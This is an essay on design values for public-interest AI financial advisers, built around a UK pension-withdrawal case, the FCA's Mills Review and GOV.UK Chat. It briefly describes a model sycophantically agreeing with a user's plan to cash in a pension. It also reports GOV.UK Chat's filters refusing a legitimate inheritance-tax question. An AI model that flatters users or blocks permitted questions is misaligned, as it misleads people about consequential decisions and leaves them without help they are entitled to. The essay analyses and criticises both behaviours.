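# Should public-interest AI advisers be neutral, paternalistic or user-directed?

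## Public-interest AI advisers and the three design values

A public-interest AI adviser is an AI system that a government or nonprofit runs or sponsors to help people with their own decisions, free of charge and without a sales interest. These decisions are ordinary but consequential, such as how to draw a pension, whether to claim a benefit or which debt to pay first. People have long taken such questions to public helplines, charities and government websites, and the organisations behind those services are starting to use language models to answer them from the same material. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for its own website, is an example. Whoever builds such a system must decide how far it should try to influence what the user does.

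A neutral adviser sets out the options and leaves the choice to the user. A paternalistic adviser pushes people towards what its designers judge to be good for them. A user-directed adviser takes what people ask for as given and helps them get it. All three often give the same answer, since someone who asks when a grant scheme closes just needs the date. They differ when a person asks for something that will probably harm them.

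### The whole-pot request

Suppose a 58-year-old saver in England earns £30,000 a year and has £60,000 in a defined contribution pension, which is a pot of invested money with no promised income. The saver asks the adviser how to withdraw all of it now.

The law has allowed this since April 2015, when the government's "pension freedoms" let anyone over a minimum age (55 at present, 57 from April 2028) empty a pot like this one. A quarter of it, £15,000, normally comes out tax-free. HM Revenue & Customs treats the other £45,000 as income of that tax year, on top of the salary. In 2026–27 the 40% rate starts at £50,270, so a saver with a £30,000 salary pays 20% on £20,270 of the taxable withdrawal (£4,054) and 40% on the remaining £24,730 (£9,892). The total tax is £13,946, which leaves the saver £46,054.

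Suppose the saver instead took £20,000 in each of three tax years. Each withdrawal would contain £5,000 tax-free and £15,000 taxable, bringing the year's income to £45,000, below the 40% band. The tax would be £3,000 a year, or £9,000 in all, if the pot does not grow and the salary and thresholds stay the same. That is £4,946 less than the tax on taking all the money at once. The saver could get most of that reduction with two equal withdrawals, one before the new tax year starts on 6 April and one after, for a total tax bill of £9,892. A saver who asks in March could therefore avoid £4,054 of tax by waiting a few weeks for half the money.

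| How the £60,000 comes out | Taxable at 20% | Taxable at 40% | Total tax | Left for the saver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | £20,270 | £24,730 | £13,946 | £46,054 |
| Evenly over two tax years | £40,540 | £4,460 | £9,892 | £50,108 |
| Evenly over three tax years | £45,000 | £0 | £9,000 | £51,000 |

Some savers could also lose benefits by withdrawing their pension. A saver on £30,000 who pays rent or supports children may still receive some universal credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, but entitlement ends when a household's savings pass £16,000. The Department for Work and Pensions ignores an untouched pension pot until its owner reaches State Pension age, which for this saver is 67, but it counts money in a bank account. So £60,000 in a pension does not affect the claim, while £46,054 in a current account ends it for as long as the balance stays above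 the limit. Spreading the money over three yearly withdrawals solves the tax problem but not this one, because the first withdrawal leaves £17,000 after tax, which is already above the limit if the saver has not spent any of it. Paying off debts with the money is normally safe, but the department can treat people as still holding savings that they gave away in order to claim.

The request may still be reasonable. The saver may be seriously ill, behind on the rent, or paying so much interest on card debt that £4,946 is the smaller cost. The adviser can calculate the tax from four numbers, but it can't tell from them what the money is for.

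### Three replies

A neutral adviser informs the user without trying to move them towards any option. It lists what the saver can do with the pot: leave it invested, buy a guaranteed income for life, draw money out in stages, or take everything. It gives the tax on each option for someone on this salary, mentions the universal credit rule and explains how to ask the pension company for a payment. If the saver asks which option is best, it explains what the answer depends on but does not recommend one.

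A paternalistic adviser opens with the £4,946, tells the saver that staged withdrawals would be better, and puts that plan at the top. A firmer version withholds the instructions for emptying the pot until the saver has spoken to a human specialist, and the firmest declines to help with that option at all. In each version, the adviser steers, slows or refuses the user for the user's own good without being asked to. If a saver writes "talk me out of it if this is stupid", an adviser that pushes back is not being paternalistic, because the saver asked for it.

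A user-directed adviser takes the user's own goals or instructions as given and helps to carry them out. When the saver asks for "all of it, now", it drafts the request to the pension company, lists the documents the saver will need, warns that the company may deduct too much tax under an emergency tax code, and explains how to claim the excess back. But a user's instructions can conflict with their goals. A saver who asks to withdraw £60,000 may want the money to clear £14,000 of card debt. The tax-free £15,000 would cover that and leave £45,000 invested. An adviser that points this out is still serving the saver's purpose, rather than its own idea of a good retirement.

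All three advisers might quote the same tax figures, but they respond differently when the saver has understood the extra £4,946 and asks again. The neutral adviser repeats that the choice belongs to the saver and points to the pension company's process. The user-directed adviser goes ahead with the paperwork. The paternalistic adviser keeps resisting, and to justify this it needs a welfare criterion, a rule for judging which outcomes are better for a person. "Less tax" is an easy rule to apply, but it leaves out every reason the saver might have for wanting the money this month.

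Neutrality is easy to confuse with impartiality, which means having no stake in which option the user picks. The paternalistic adviser above is impartial because the public body that runs it earns nothing from staged withdrawals. A pension company that describes every option in even-handed language is neutral in manner, but it is not impartial if it collects fees only while the money stays invested. A public service can therefore recommend options without breaking a promise to be impartial.

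The three values are extremes, and real services mix them, often by task. One adviser could be neutral about whether to empty a pension pot, user-directed about filling in the forms, and paternalistic when the saver mentions that a stranger phoned offering to invest the proceeds. Services can also apply each value to different degrees. Mentioning the tax bill first steers the saver less than withholding a form does, and even a plain list of options has to put one of them first.

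### Guidance in Britain and the line at a recommendation

British services staffed by people already handle requests like this one. The Money and Pensions Service is a public body sponsored by the Department for Work and Pensions and funded largely by levies on financial firms and pension schemes. It took over three older guidance services under 2018 legislation. Since 2021 it has served the public as MoneyHelper, which covers debt, benefits, savings and pensions through a website, phone lines and webchat.

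One of the three older services was Pension Wise, which the government created in 2015 to accompany the pension freedoms. Before then, most people with a pension pot bought an annuity, a guaranteed income for life, partly because taking a large pot as cash incurred heavy tax. The reform left people in their fifties with several options and no obvious default. Pension Wise offers anyone aged 50 or over with a defined contribution pension a free appointment, by phone or in person, in which a specialist explains the options and how they are taxed but does not recommend one. Pension Wise Digital lets people cover the same topics online without a specialist.

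That restraint reflects the four levels of help with money in British regulation. The lowest is information, which covers facts such as the tax-free quarter. The next is guidance, which explains options and consequences without recommending a choice to a particular person. Guidance can still be quite personal, and working out that this saver would pay £13,946 is an example. Above it is targeted support, which began in 2026 and lets authorised firms suggest options they have designed for groups of similar customers. A pension company might tell all customers who are still earning and ask to cash in a mid-sized pot that staged withdrawals tend to suit people in their position. The highest level is regulated advice, a personal recommendation that only an authorised firm may give and must answer for. Telling this saver "You should take £20,000 this year and leave the rest" about a personal pension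 would be regulated advice.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, oversees the upper rungs and has been trying to get firms to use them. On 1 December 2026 it set out updated rules and guidance. According to the FCA's *Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions* (2026), these will give firms the confidence to offer more help to hundreds of thousands of people. Targeted support and the December changes both concern what firms may do for their customers. Pension Wise and MoneyHelper work on the guidance rung, and an AI adviser set up on the same basis would start there too.

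The rungs only partly match the three design values. A public service that stays on the guidance rung cannot tell a user "you should take it in stages", which pulls it towards neutrality. But it can still use delay, emphasis or a discouraging order of options, so it could be fairly paternalistic without making a recommendation. Regulated advice need not be paternalistic, because the client has usually asked for the recommendation and paid for it. User direction has a counterpart in finance, the "execution-only" service, in which a firm carries out a customer's order without advising on it.

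*FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, acknowledged in October 2026 that AI "can also blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, while tools set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. This is awkward for a public service. If ChatGPT tells the saver to take the money in stages, no British financial regulator will hold its maker to the standards of an adviser, but the same recommendation from a public body's pension tool would look much more like regulated advice.

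### The Mills Review and its seventh recommendation

The most developed British proposal for a public-interest AI adviser comes from inside the FCA. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, one of the regulator's executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups, a comparison with other countries and responses to a consultation paper. Published on 6 July 2026, it made seven recommendations to the board. Six deal with the regulator's usual business, such as the boundary of what it regulates, its programme for helping firms test AI, and its own use of AI in supervision.

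The seventh is of a different kind. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) recommended that the FCA consider convening work to develop a free AI-enabled "financial capability" service that would offer reliable information, guidance and support from trusted sources. Financial capability is the British policy term for the ability to manage money and make sound decisions about it.

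Part of the case for public-interest AI advisers is unmet need. Mills noted that only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice and that about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. AI could support far more people at lower cost. But if the most capable models are available only by subscription, or inside products from companies with something to sell, the people who would gain most from help will find it hardest to get, and those who do get it may be relying on a source with a conflict of interest. Mills also pointed out that people already ask general-purpose chatbots about their finances. Without a public service, they would have to rely on whatever AI they could find or go without help.

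The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the FCA to have regard to consumers' differing experience and expertise, and to their need for timely information and advice that is accurate and fit for purpose. Mills argued that these duties matter more as AI comes between people and the information they rely on.

These are good reasons for a service that is free, accurate and without a sales interest, but they help much less in deciding how it should answer the saver. The access argument would support a neutral, paternalistic or user-directed adviser equally well, as long as it was free. Only the point about existing chatbots has some bearing on style. It counts against extreme reticence, because a saver who can get a straight recommendation from a commercial model may not stay long with a public one that only lists options.

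Mills left open how the service would be delivered. It could follow a "sovereign-style" or public-interest model, join up with existing services, or rely on a partnership with trusted outside providers. This might mean bringing existing services together behind a single interface, commissioning a third party to build something, or letting the industry deliver it under public-interest governance. Mills thought the FCA could act alone, depending on its resources and how it interprets its powers, but preferred a broad partnership. The Money and Pensions Service might run the operation, with the FCA as convenor and "strategic sponsor". Other partners would include the Treasury, the Financial Ombudsman Service (which settles customers' disputes with firms), the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (which pays out when firms fail), regulated firms, consumer organisations and the debt advice sector.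 Mills conceded that their incentives may not fully align.

The choice of route affects impartiality more than neutrality. A service that pension companies build and pay for has an incentive to keep pots invested, even if its answers read as balanced. Public-interest governance is the proposed safeguard, but Mills left its terms for later.

Mills came close to taking a position on steering when writing that the service must respect the principle that "consumers remain responsible for their own financial decisions", and that the aim is to give people free, fair and impartial information for informed and accountable choices. This principle excludes an adviser that decides for savers without their authority. It makes savers responsible for the results of their decisions but leaves open how strongly anyone may push them beforehand. A person can be pushed hard and still be the one who decides.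 For example, a saver whom a public adviser turns away can still ring the pension company and take the £60,000.

Elsewhere the wording suggests different design values. "Impartial" information and guidance suggests a neutral service. A design "to support better consumer outcomes" suggests that someone has a view on which outcomes are better, and in the foreword Mills goes further by writing of consumers making "healthy" decisions. Mills also calls there for empowering citizens, which is closer to user direction. The glossary defines a service as deceptive if it pushes or tricks its users into decisions that could be at odds with their "interests, preferences or informed consent". That definition describes bad steering well when the three agree, but in the whole-pot request they may conflict. The saver's financial interest favours waiting, but the saver's stated preference is to have the money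 now, and their consent is informed once they have seen the tax table.

The report's main framework, a spectrum of AI autonomy, does not settle the matter either. Mills arranged AI systems along it according to the human's role. At one end, the human operates the AI as a tool. In the middle, the AI compares options and makes recommendations while the human decides, or it prepares actions for the human to approve. At the far end, the AI acts continuously within agreed limits while the human watches. Mills wrote that the FCA's own supervisory AI may recommend and prepare actions but should not act unsupervised. The seventh recommendation does not place the public service anywhere on the spectrum. In any case, the spectrum measures how much the AI does, whereas the three design values concern whose judgement it follows. An agent with full authority to move money could therefore be entirely user-directed,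 and a system that only answers questions could be paternalistic.

Mills left the question to the FCA and others. The first action under the seventh recommendation is for the FCA to work with the Money and Pensions Service, the Treasury, consumer organisations, regulated firms and technical experts to define the service's objectives, scope and "core design principles".

### The FCA's response

When the report came out in July, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said that the recommendations "build on work the FCA has been doing", according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*. That description fits most of the recommendations better than the seventh, because the FCA has no comparable adviser of its own to build on.

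A fuller answer came on 19 October in Rusu's speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), Rusu said that the regulator was taking six of the seven recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes did not name the one left out. The public-interest service seems the most likely omission, because it would need partners, money and possibly a generous reading of the FCA's powers, while most of the others extend things the FCA already does. But the omitted recommendation could also be Mills's first, to secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter (the legal boundary of what the FCA oversees), because redrawing that boundary can require legislation. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported that, three days after the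 speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, stressed that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI.

So the count of six does not establish that the FCA has turned the public service down. Even if the service was the missing item, the FCA might have rejected it, passed it to the Treasury and the Money and Pensions Service, or had no existing programme to put it in. On 30 November the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, addressed the wider subject in a speech, *Financial capability in a digital age* (Rathi, 2026), at an event on the future of financial capability. The speech shows that the FCA's leadership was still paying attention to the subject, but not whether the FCA intends to convene the service that Mills proposed.

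## Neutrality and guidance without a recommendation

A public body that promises neutral help could be promising any of four things: that the people who run the service have no stake in what the user picks, that the service never recommends an option, that it gives every option equal space, or that it has no effect on the choice. A service can keep one of these promises without keeping the others, and most arguments for neutrality support only one or two of them.

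### Four meanings of neutrality

Impartiality means having no stake in the saver's choice, and the Money and Pensions Service achieves this with almost no effort. The government behind it has a small stake. It collects £4,946 more in tax if the saver withdraws everything at once rather than over three years, and it may pay more in benefits later if the saver has nothing left. But these interests pull in opposite directions and are remote from the people who write the guidance, so the conflict of interest is much weaker than that of a pension company that earns fees.

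A rule against making recommendations restricts what an adviser may say. MoneyHelper's *Pensions live chat* page says that its specialists may ask about a person's finances to tailor the guidance, but "can't tell you what the best option is for you" because the FCA has not authorised the service to advise. So a specialist who knows a saver's salary and debts, and thinks that waiting until April is plainly better, can set out both tax bills but can't recommend waiting.

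Giving each option equal space suits pensions badly, because some options need more warnings than others. Pension Wise explains six options. Taking the whole pot needs warnings about tax and universal credit, while leaving it alone needs neither. If each option gets 80 words, the adviser has to cut warnings from the first or pad the second.

The most demanding standard of neutrality is that guidance should have no effect on what people decide, and hardly anyone who asks for help would want that. A saver who learns about the 40% band and decides to wait has changed their plans because of a fact. There would be little reason to pay for guidance that never had this effect.

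### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Political philosophers met the same ambiguity when they asked whether a liberal state should be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. In *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), Charles Larmore took neutrality to mean that a government may not justify its decisions by claiming that one way of life is intrinsically better than another. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect and gave up on the latter as impracticable, because any constitution makes some ways of life easier to sustain than others.

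In a 1989 article, *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality*, Will Kymlicka had already named the two ideas "justificatory" and "consequential" neutrality and argued that liberals should want only the justificatory kind. If people are free to choose how to live and have to bear the costs, some ways of life will lose followers. A government that tried to even out the results would have to interfere with the choices that produced them.

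By this standard, an adviser is neutral if no part of its answer depends on judging one way of life better than another, such as a cautious retirement over a spendthrift one. A neutral adviser can still influence what people do, and can even make recommendations. Rawls held that some things, which he called "primary goods", are useful to people whatever else they want, and he included income and wealth among them. When the saver is in no hurry, the advice to "take half now and half after 6 April" rests on a reason of this kind, because an extra £4,054 is as useful for a cruise as for a new boiler. A balanced list of options would fail Larmore's test, even though it recommends nothing, if an official wrote it hoping that its dullness would put people off cashing in their pensions.

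Larmore, Rawls and Kymlicka were writing about laws and institutions. Advice is easier to ignore than these, so it may need less justification. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that governments may promote worthwhile ways of life, preferably without coercion, and a chatbot's suggestion is one of the least coercive forms of government action.

### The case for a neutral public adviser

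The case for neutrality has three premises. Citizens differ about what makes a life go well. The state has unusual authority, so its recommendation would carry more weight than the same words from a friend or a commercial website. And the adviser knows only what the user has told it. On this view, a public adviser should explain the options without recommending one.

People disagree about the good life even in ordinary decisions about money. Thinks Insight and Strategy's *Testing the impact of personalised guidance on lump sum withdrawal decisions* drew on interviews with 12 people, most of them aged 55 to 65. Interviewees wanted to be "comfortable" in retirement but meant different things by it. One wanted to be able to treat the family now and then, while another wanted enough to pay for medical care if their health failed quickly. An adviser would have to rank those aims in order to rank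 the interviewees' options.

But people disagree much less about means than about ends. Hardly anyone wants to pay £4,054 to receive half their money in March instead of April, unless those few weeks matter to them. The premise therefore gives an adviser reason to stay silent about what retirement is for, but much less reason to stay silent when one route to the user's own goal is cheaper than another.

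There is good evidence that people treat the state as an authority, at least on facts. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes the GOV.UK team's user tests of the tool. People took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. Some users overestimated its accuracy because of the GOV.UK brand, and some thought its answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Even after the team redesigned the introductory messages, just under 80% of participants understood that the tool could give inaccurate information.

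Many users would probably defer as readily to a recommendation. But omissions carry authority too, since readers may conclude that an option missing from an official list does not exist. The British state also gives directive advice in other areas without much controversy. The National Health Service tells people to stop smoking, partly because they will listen. An adviser's authority makes a bad recommendation more harmful and a good one more useful, so it strengthens the case for neutrality only where the adviser is likely to be wrong.

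The third premise, the missing facts, therefore matters. GOV.UK Chat has no access to personal records. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their information, which the service did not support. A system that cannot see the saver's rent arrears should not tell them to wait.

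However, the adviser can often get the missing facts by asking. GOV.UK Chat already asks clarifying questions when a query is ambiguous, and its team is working on handing users over to departmental staff. If facts are still missing, the adviser can make its answer conditional: "If you don't need the money before 6 April, splitting the withdrawal would save you £4,054." MoneyHelper's specialists can ask for the facts but are still not allowed to say which option is best, so missing facts cannot be the only reason they don't recommend one.

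After a few good questions, the adviser is mostly left with how the saver weighs one aim against another, which is where the argument for neutrality began. That argument is strong against an adviser that tells people what to want, but weak against one that lets them state their aims and then tells them which option achieves those aims at the lowest cost.

### Why no presentation is neutral

The main objection to neutral advice is that nobody can give it. An adviser has to decide what to say first, how much to say and what to leave out, and each decision affects what people choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this argument famous with the example of a cafeteria. The manager has to put some food first, and customers tend to take more of whatever they see first.

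Two replies to the whole-pot request could contain the same facts in a different order. One could open with "Yes, you can take all of it", give the steps for contacting the pension company, and mention the £13,946 tax bill in its fourth paragraph. The other could open with the tax bill and end with the steps. Neither includes a recommendation, but more savers would probably go ahead after reading the first.

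*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, describes a test of GOV.UK Chat in which someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment. The answer began with a firm "No" and only later suggested checking total income, which would matter to anyone whose other income took them over the £35,000 threshold. Someone who stopped after the first line could have reached the wrong conclusion, even though the answer included the right caveat.

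Omissions can be worse, because the reader cannot find the missing information by reading further. When the consumer organisation Which? asked about tax on rent, the chatbot explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free but left out that landlords must choose between this allowance and deducting their actual expenses. A landlord with £4,000 of allowable repairs who relied on that answer could claim the allowance and pay tax on £3,000 more than necessary.

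Linking to the source pages helps people check an answer, but it doesn't make the answer neutral. As Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* points out, a service that provides links has still selected the information and answered in its own voice. A search engine also ranks its results, but it leaves users to read and combine several pages themselves, whereas a chatbot does this for them.

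None of the obvious ways to avoid influencing the choice works. Shuffling the options would remove a systematic bias across thousands of users, but each saver would still see them in one particular order. Including every relevant fact makes the answer longer, so readers miss more of it. Refusing to answer also affects the choice, because the saver then carries on with their existing plan.

Defenders of neutrality can accept all of this and reply that influencing users unavoidably is different from trying to influence them. An adviser has to put something first, so what matters is its reason for the order. One designer puts the tax bill at the top because users who miss it misunderstand their position, and would keep it there even if it led more people to cash in. Another puts it at the top because it discourages withdrawals, and would move it if it stopped doing so. Only the second designer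 is steering users, they would say, even though the two screens are identical. This is the philosophers' distinction again, since the reasons for the order can be neutral even though its effects are not.

The reply is reasonable, but it gets weaker once a service measures how its presentation affects users' choices. Suppose a test shows that putting the form first raises full withdrawals by ten percentage points. Whoever then picks the order knows what effect it will have. They can still choose an order for ease of understanding, but they can no longer say that the effect was none of their concern. A public adviser that evaluates itself properly will collect many such results, so it needs a published rule for choosing between versions, such as "use the one that users understand best".

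### Dispositions from the underlying model

Language models complicate the reply further, because much of their influence comes from people outside the service. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that the tool runs on the same model as Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. The official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, October 2025), names the model as Claude Sonnet 4 and states that the GOV.UK team did no training of its own. The team instructs the model to ignore its training data and use only GOV.UK content.

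That instruction can usually keep outside facts out of an answer, but it cannot remove the model's habits of expression. Developers train their models to give answers that people rate as helpful and that fit the company's rules, and this affects how readily a model warns, reassures, hedges or agrees. If a saver writes "I've decided to cash it all in, which seems sensible", a model prone to sycophancy may open by agreeing, even though every fact in its reply comes from an official page. No civil servant intended this, and perhaps nobody at the developer did, but a public body that deploys the model is responsible for finding out how its answers are biased.

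The published tests of GOV.UK Chat do not seem to cover whether its answers push people towards one lawful option. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria that guided the work: groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability and reputational safety. An answer could do well on all six and still favour one option over another. The product manager, Sam Dub, told a reader who asked a question that the team had chosen its model for accuracy at an acceptable speed.

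Evaluators could build a test for lean fairly easily. They could send two versions of the same pension question, one hinting that the user wants to withdraw money and the other that the user wants to wait, and compare what the answers put first and how strongly they warn the user. They would have to repeat the test with each new model, because the team built GOV.UK Chat to allow model upgrades.

The United States depends in the same way on a different supplier. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reported that America.gov opened in September 2026 with Google as its technology partner and answers from more than 29,000 official sources. It only provides information for now, but the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027.

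### How GOV.UK Chat avoids giving advice

GOV.UK Chat is a good example of neutrality built into software. When it launched in the GOV.UK app in May 2026, the Government Digital Service told users in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that the tool "does not attempt to provide advice". Several parts of the system enforce this promise at different stages.

The team decides what the model can read before anyone asks a question. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but filters remove those that are likely to hold personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot. About 100,000 pages remained when DSIT published its record. Software splits these into roughly 700,000 passages, keeping the headings, and stores a numerical representation of each passage's meaning.

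The system first checks a user's question for personal details such as phone and card numbers. A guardrail blocks inappropriate queries before the system writes any answer. A router, itself a language model, then classifies the message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content could answer, and picks a response strategy to match. "How much of my pension is tax-free?" should go through to retrieval, while "Should I cash in my pension?" should get a polite refusal and a pointer to somewhere more useful.

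If a question passes, the system searches for passages with a similar meaning and ranks more current and relevant types of document higher. The model then writes an answer under the groundedness rule, which requires it to follow the retrieved passages strictly. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer and directs the user to the closest guidance. A second guardrail then uses a language model again to check whether the draft gives advice and to assess its tone and quality. The user sees the answer, with links to its source pages, only if it passes.

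This design gives good control over where the facts come from and whether the answer contains a recommendation, but less control over emphasis. The ranking step determines which passages the model sees, and the model determines which of them come first. GOV.UK is not a neutral source either, since its pages explain government policy in the government's words. An answer grounded in those pages inherits any slant they have. According to the app's technical documentation, *GOV.UK Chat*, some configuration files are in a private code repository, so outsiders cannot inspect the whole set-up.

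The filters also block questions that a neutral adviser could answer. A writer for Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and got replies such as "I cannot give advice". On the third attempt, the message was instead that the response did not meet the service's content guidelines. The refusals seem to have come from the router and the later message from the guardrail. Rewording the question as "How do I reduce the value of my estate for inheritance tax purposes?" did not help. GOV.UK publishes the rules on tax-free gifts, and a neutral adviser could have listed them without recommending a gift. The router seems to have treated a question about means as a request for advice. Arguing for neutrality on the grounds that people disagree about ends encourages this mistake.

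Later versions may move further from neutrality. The Government Digital Service's *Actions, skills and modes* sketches an assistant that changes its behaviour with the subject. For someone expecting a first child, it might use an exploratory mode that presents options and avoids "premature commitment". For someone planning retirement, it might use a careful mode with extra verification and "more friction". This is only a design idea, but someone would have to decide which subjects call for friction.

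### What Pension Wise users know and do

Pension Wise offers guidance without recommendations, and the research company Ipsos MORI evaluated it every year from 2016/17 to 2019/20. For the Department for Work and Pensions' *Pension Wise service evaluation 2017/18* (2018), interviewers surveyed 1,976 people about a month after the appointments they had booked, and 856 of them again at around three months. They also surveyed a comparison group of 936 people who were eligible but had not had an appointment, including 784 who had not visited the website either. The researchers weighted this group to match Pension Wise customers on key demographics and on how soon they meant to use their pension.

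Customers knew much more than non-users. On each of eight true-or-false statements, the share who were sure of the right answer was at least 20 percentage points higher among customers. For example, 61% of customers knew for certain that they could take the whole pot in one go, against 25% of non-users. *Pension Wise service evaluation 2018/19* (Shanmugarasa, Hughes and Shah, 2020) also included people who had used the online version without a specialist. Average scores were 72% after an appointment, 64% after the online version and 46% for non-users. A year later, *Pension Wise service evaluation* (Hughes, Pinakova and Shah, 2020) found similar averages of 70%, 64% and 43%.

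In the 2017/18 surveys, customers were also more likely than non-users to have spoken to their pension provider about their options within three months (63% against 18%). Among people who had not yet settled their arrangements, 61% of customers had looked at the tax implications, compared with 26% of non-users. Far fewer had shopped around for quotes (19% of customers and 5% of non-users).

These gaps probably overstate what the appointments achieved, because people who book an hour with a pensions specialist are already unusual. Weighting can match them with non-users on demographics, but not easily on how organised they are or how much they care about the decision. In 2019/20, more than half of appointment customers said that before their appointment they had already worked out the income they would need in retirement, compared with 34% of non-users in the 2017/18 survey. The department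 accepted that its evaluation could not prove that the appointments caused the differences. Trials that randomly varied how people heard about Pension Wise could avoid this problem, but they mainly measured whether people took up the offer.

Still, some of the knowledge very likely came from the service. In an appointment, customers spend 45 to 60 minutes on the same options that the survey covered, and 88% of customers in 2019/20 said Pension Wise had improved their understanding.

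Among Pension Wise customers, 57% of those who had an appointment and 39% of those who used the online version said the service had led them to change how they would take their pension. Hughes and colleagues noted that the service "does not aim to change" these choices. Pension Wise is therefore close to what Rawls and Kymlicka described, a body with neutral aims and large effects. The 57% isn't evidence of hidden steering, because customers who changed their plans in opposite directions would produce the same figure.

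Some savers may have moved towards taking cash. *Pension Freedom Day in the United Kingdom* (Loibl and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who were eligible to use the new pension freedoms and found that almost half planned to take a lump sum. Those who knew more about the rules were more likely to plan one. Perhaps people who wanted cash had read up on how to get it, but neutral information may not make savers more cautious.

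### Generic guidance against a suggested amount

The Pension Wise surveys cannot show whether people would decide better if the adviser also suggested an option. Thinks Insight and Strategy tested this around the end of 2023 in a randomised online trial for the Association of British Insurers (ABI), the trade body for insurers and long-term savings companies. According to Financial Planning Today's *Personalised guidance will enhance decision making*, the ABI released the results a week after the FCA said it was reviewing the boundary between advice and guidance.

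The 3,105 participants were aged 55 to 66 and had defined contribution pensions. Each read a scenario much like the whole-pot request. In it, they were 62, earned £40,271 and had gone to their provider's website to withdraw their whole £20,000 pot. They had no cash savings, needed to repay a £10,000 loan immediately and wanted to use whatever they could spare to help a granddaughter with bills.

The researchers counted any withdrawal between £11,800 and £13,300 as correct (the range in Scotland was slightly different). The lower limit is the amount needed to clear the £10,000 loan. The participant pays 20% tax on three-quarters of the withdrawal and so keeps 85% of it, and £10,000 divided by 0.85 is about £11,765. The upper limit is the most the participant can withdraw without paying 40% tax. The salary leaves room for £9,999 of taxable income before that rate starts, and £9,999 divided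 by 0.75 is about £13,332.

Participants saw one of four versions of the provider's guidance. The Money and Pensions Service's *Personalised Guidance* summarises how they differed.

| Version | What it contained | Participants | Correct withdrawal | Said the guidance helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | General information | 799 | 14% | 84% |
| Personalised | Information on the tax this person would pay | 779 | 9% | 89% |
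| Personalised option | The same, plus a specific suggestion | 758 | 64% | 93% |
| Personalised option with button | The same, plus a button to select it | 769 | 76% | 91% |

The personalised version without a suggestion is closest to what a careful neutral adviser would offer, and it did worst. Telling people their own tax position lowered the share of correct answers from 14% to 9%. Thinks Insight and Strategy concluded that more information can lead to poorer outcomes. Most mistakes were overly cautious, with 67% of those given generic guidance and 72% of those given the personalised version withdrawing too little to clear the loan after tax.

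Suggesting an amount greatly changed participants' answers, apparently because they accepted the suggestion rather than because they understood more. In the version with a button, 74% chose exactly £13,300, which was the right answer and evidently the suggested amount. Comprehension scores were broadly similar across the four versions. On the question of whether people must take a tax-free lump sum when they access a pension, 68% of the generic group answered correctly, compared with 52% and 55% of the two groups that saw a suggestion.

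People can find guidance helpful and still make the wrong decision. Of those who saw personalised information without a suggestion, 89% said it had helped them decide (last column of the table), but only 9% got the decision right. Pension Wise's 94% satisfaction rate among appointment customers in 2019/20 is therefore weak evidence about whether they went on to decide well.

The trial's result may not apply to neutral guidance in general. The Association of British Insurers had an interest in the result. In *New research shows that personalising guidance can significantly improve financial decision making*, it said the findings "add weight" to proposals to let its members offer more tailored help. The researchers also chose lump-sum withdrawals because they saw a clear opportunity for personalised guidance to help. The decision was hypothetical, and participants had to make it from one page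 of guidance. Outside the trial, many would have looked further: 56% of the generic group said they would want more information from elsewhere, compared with 45% of those who saw a suggestion.

The scenario also specified what the person wanted. In reality, someone might choose to withdraw the full £20,000 now and pay about £1,000 more tax than if they took part of it next year, because the granddaughter's bills are urgent. The trial would count that choice as wrong. It therefore shows that suggestions work very well when the goal is clear and only the arithmetic remains, but it cannot show that they work when the adviser has to guess the goal.

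It also shows that the rule against recommendations may do little to restrain an adviser. The Association of British Insurers' *Our research findings* says that personalised guidance would not be a tailored recommendation, and would only suggest what customers should consider and narrow their options. Yet about three-quarters of participants chose exactly the amount shown beside the button.

For the 58-year-old saver on £30,000, the equivalent figure is about £27,000, the most they can withdraw this tax year without paying 40% tax on any of it. An adviser on the guidance rung could calculate this and state it as a fact about tax. Many savers would probably then withdraw £27,000, including some who needed only enough to clear a £14,000 card debt.

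## Paternalism and steering people for their own good

If most people choose whatever figure an adviser shows them, the adviser's designers have a lot of influence over what savers do. They might judge that withdrawing £27,000 would be better for this saver than withdrawing £60,000, and build the adviser to get the saver to withdraw the smaller sum. That looks paternalistic, but philosophers and economists disagree about how much steering the word covers.

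### Which acts of an adviser are paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values.

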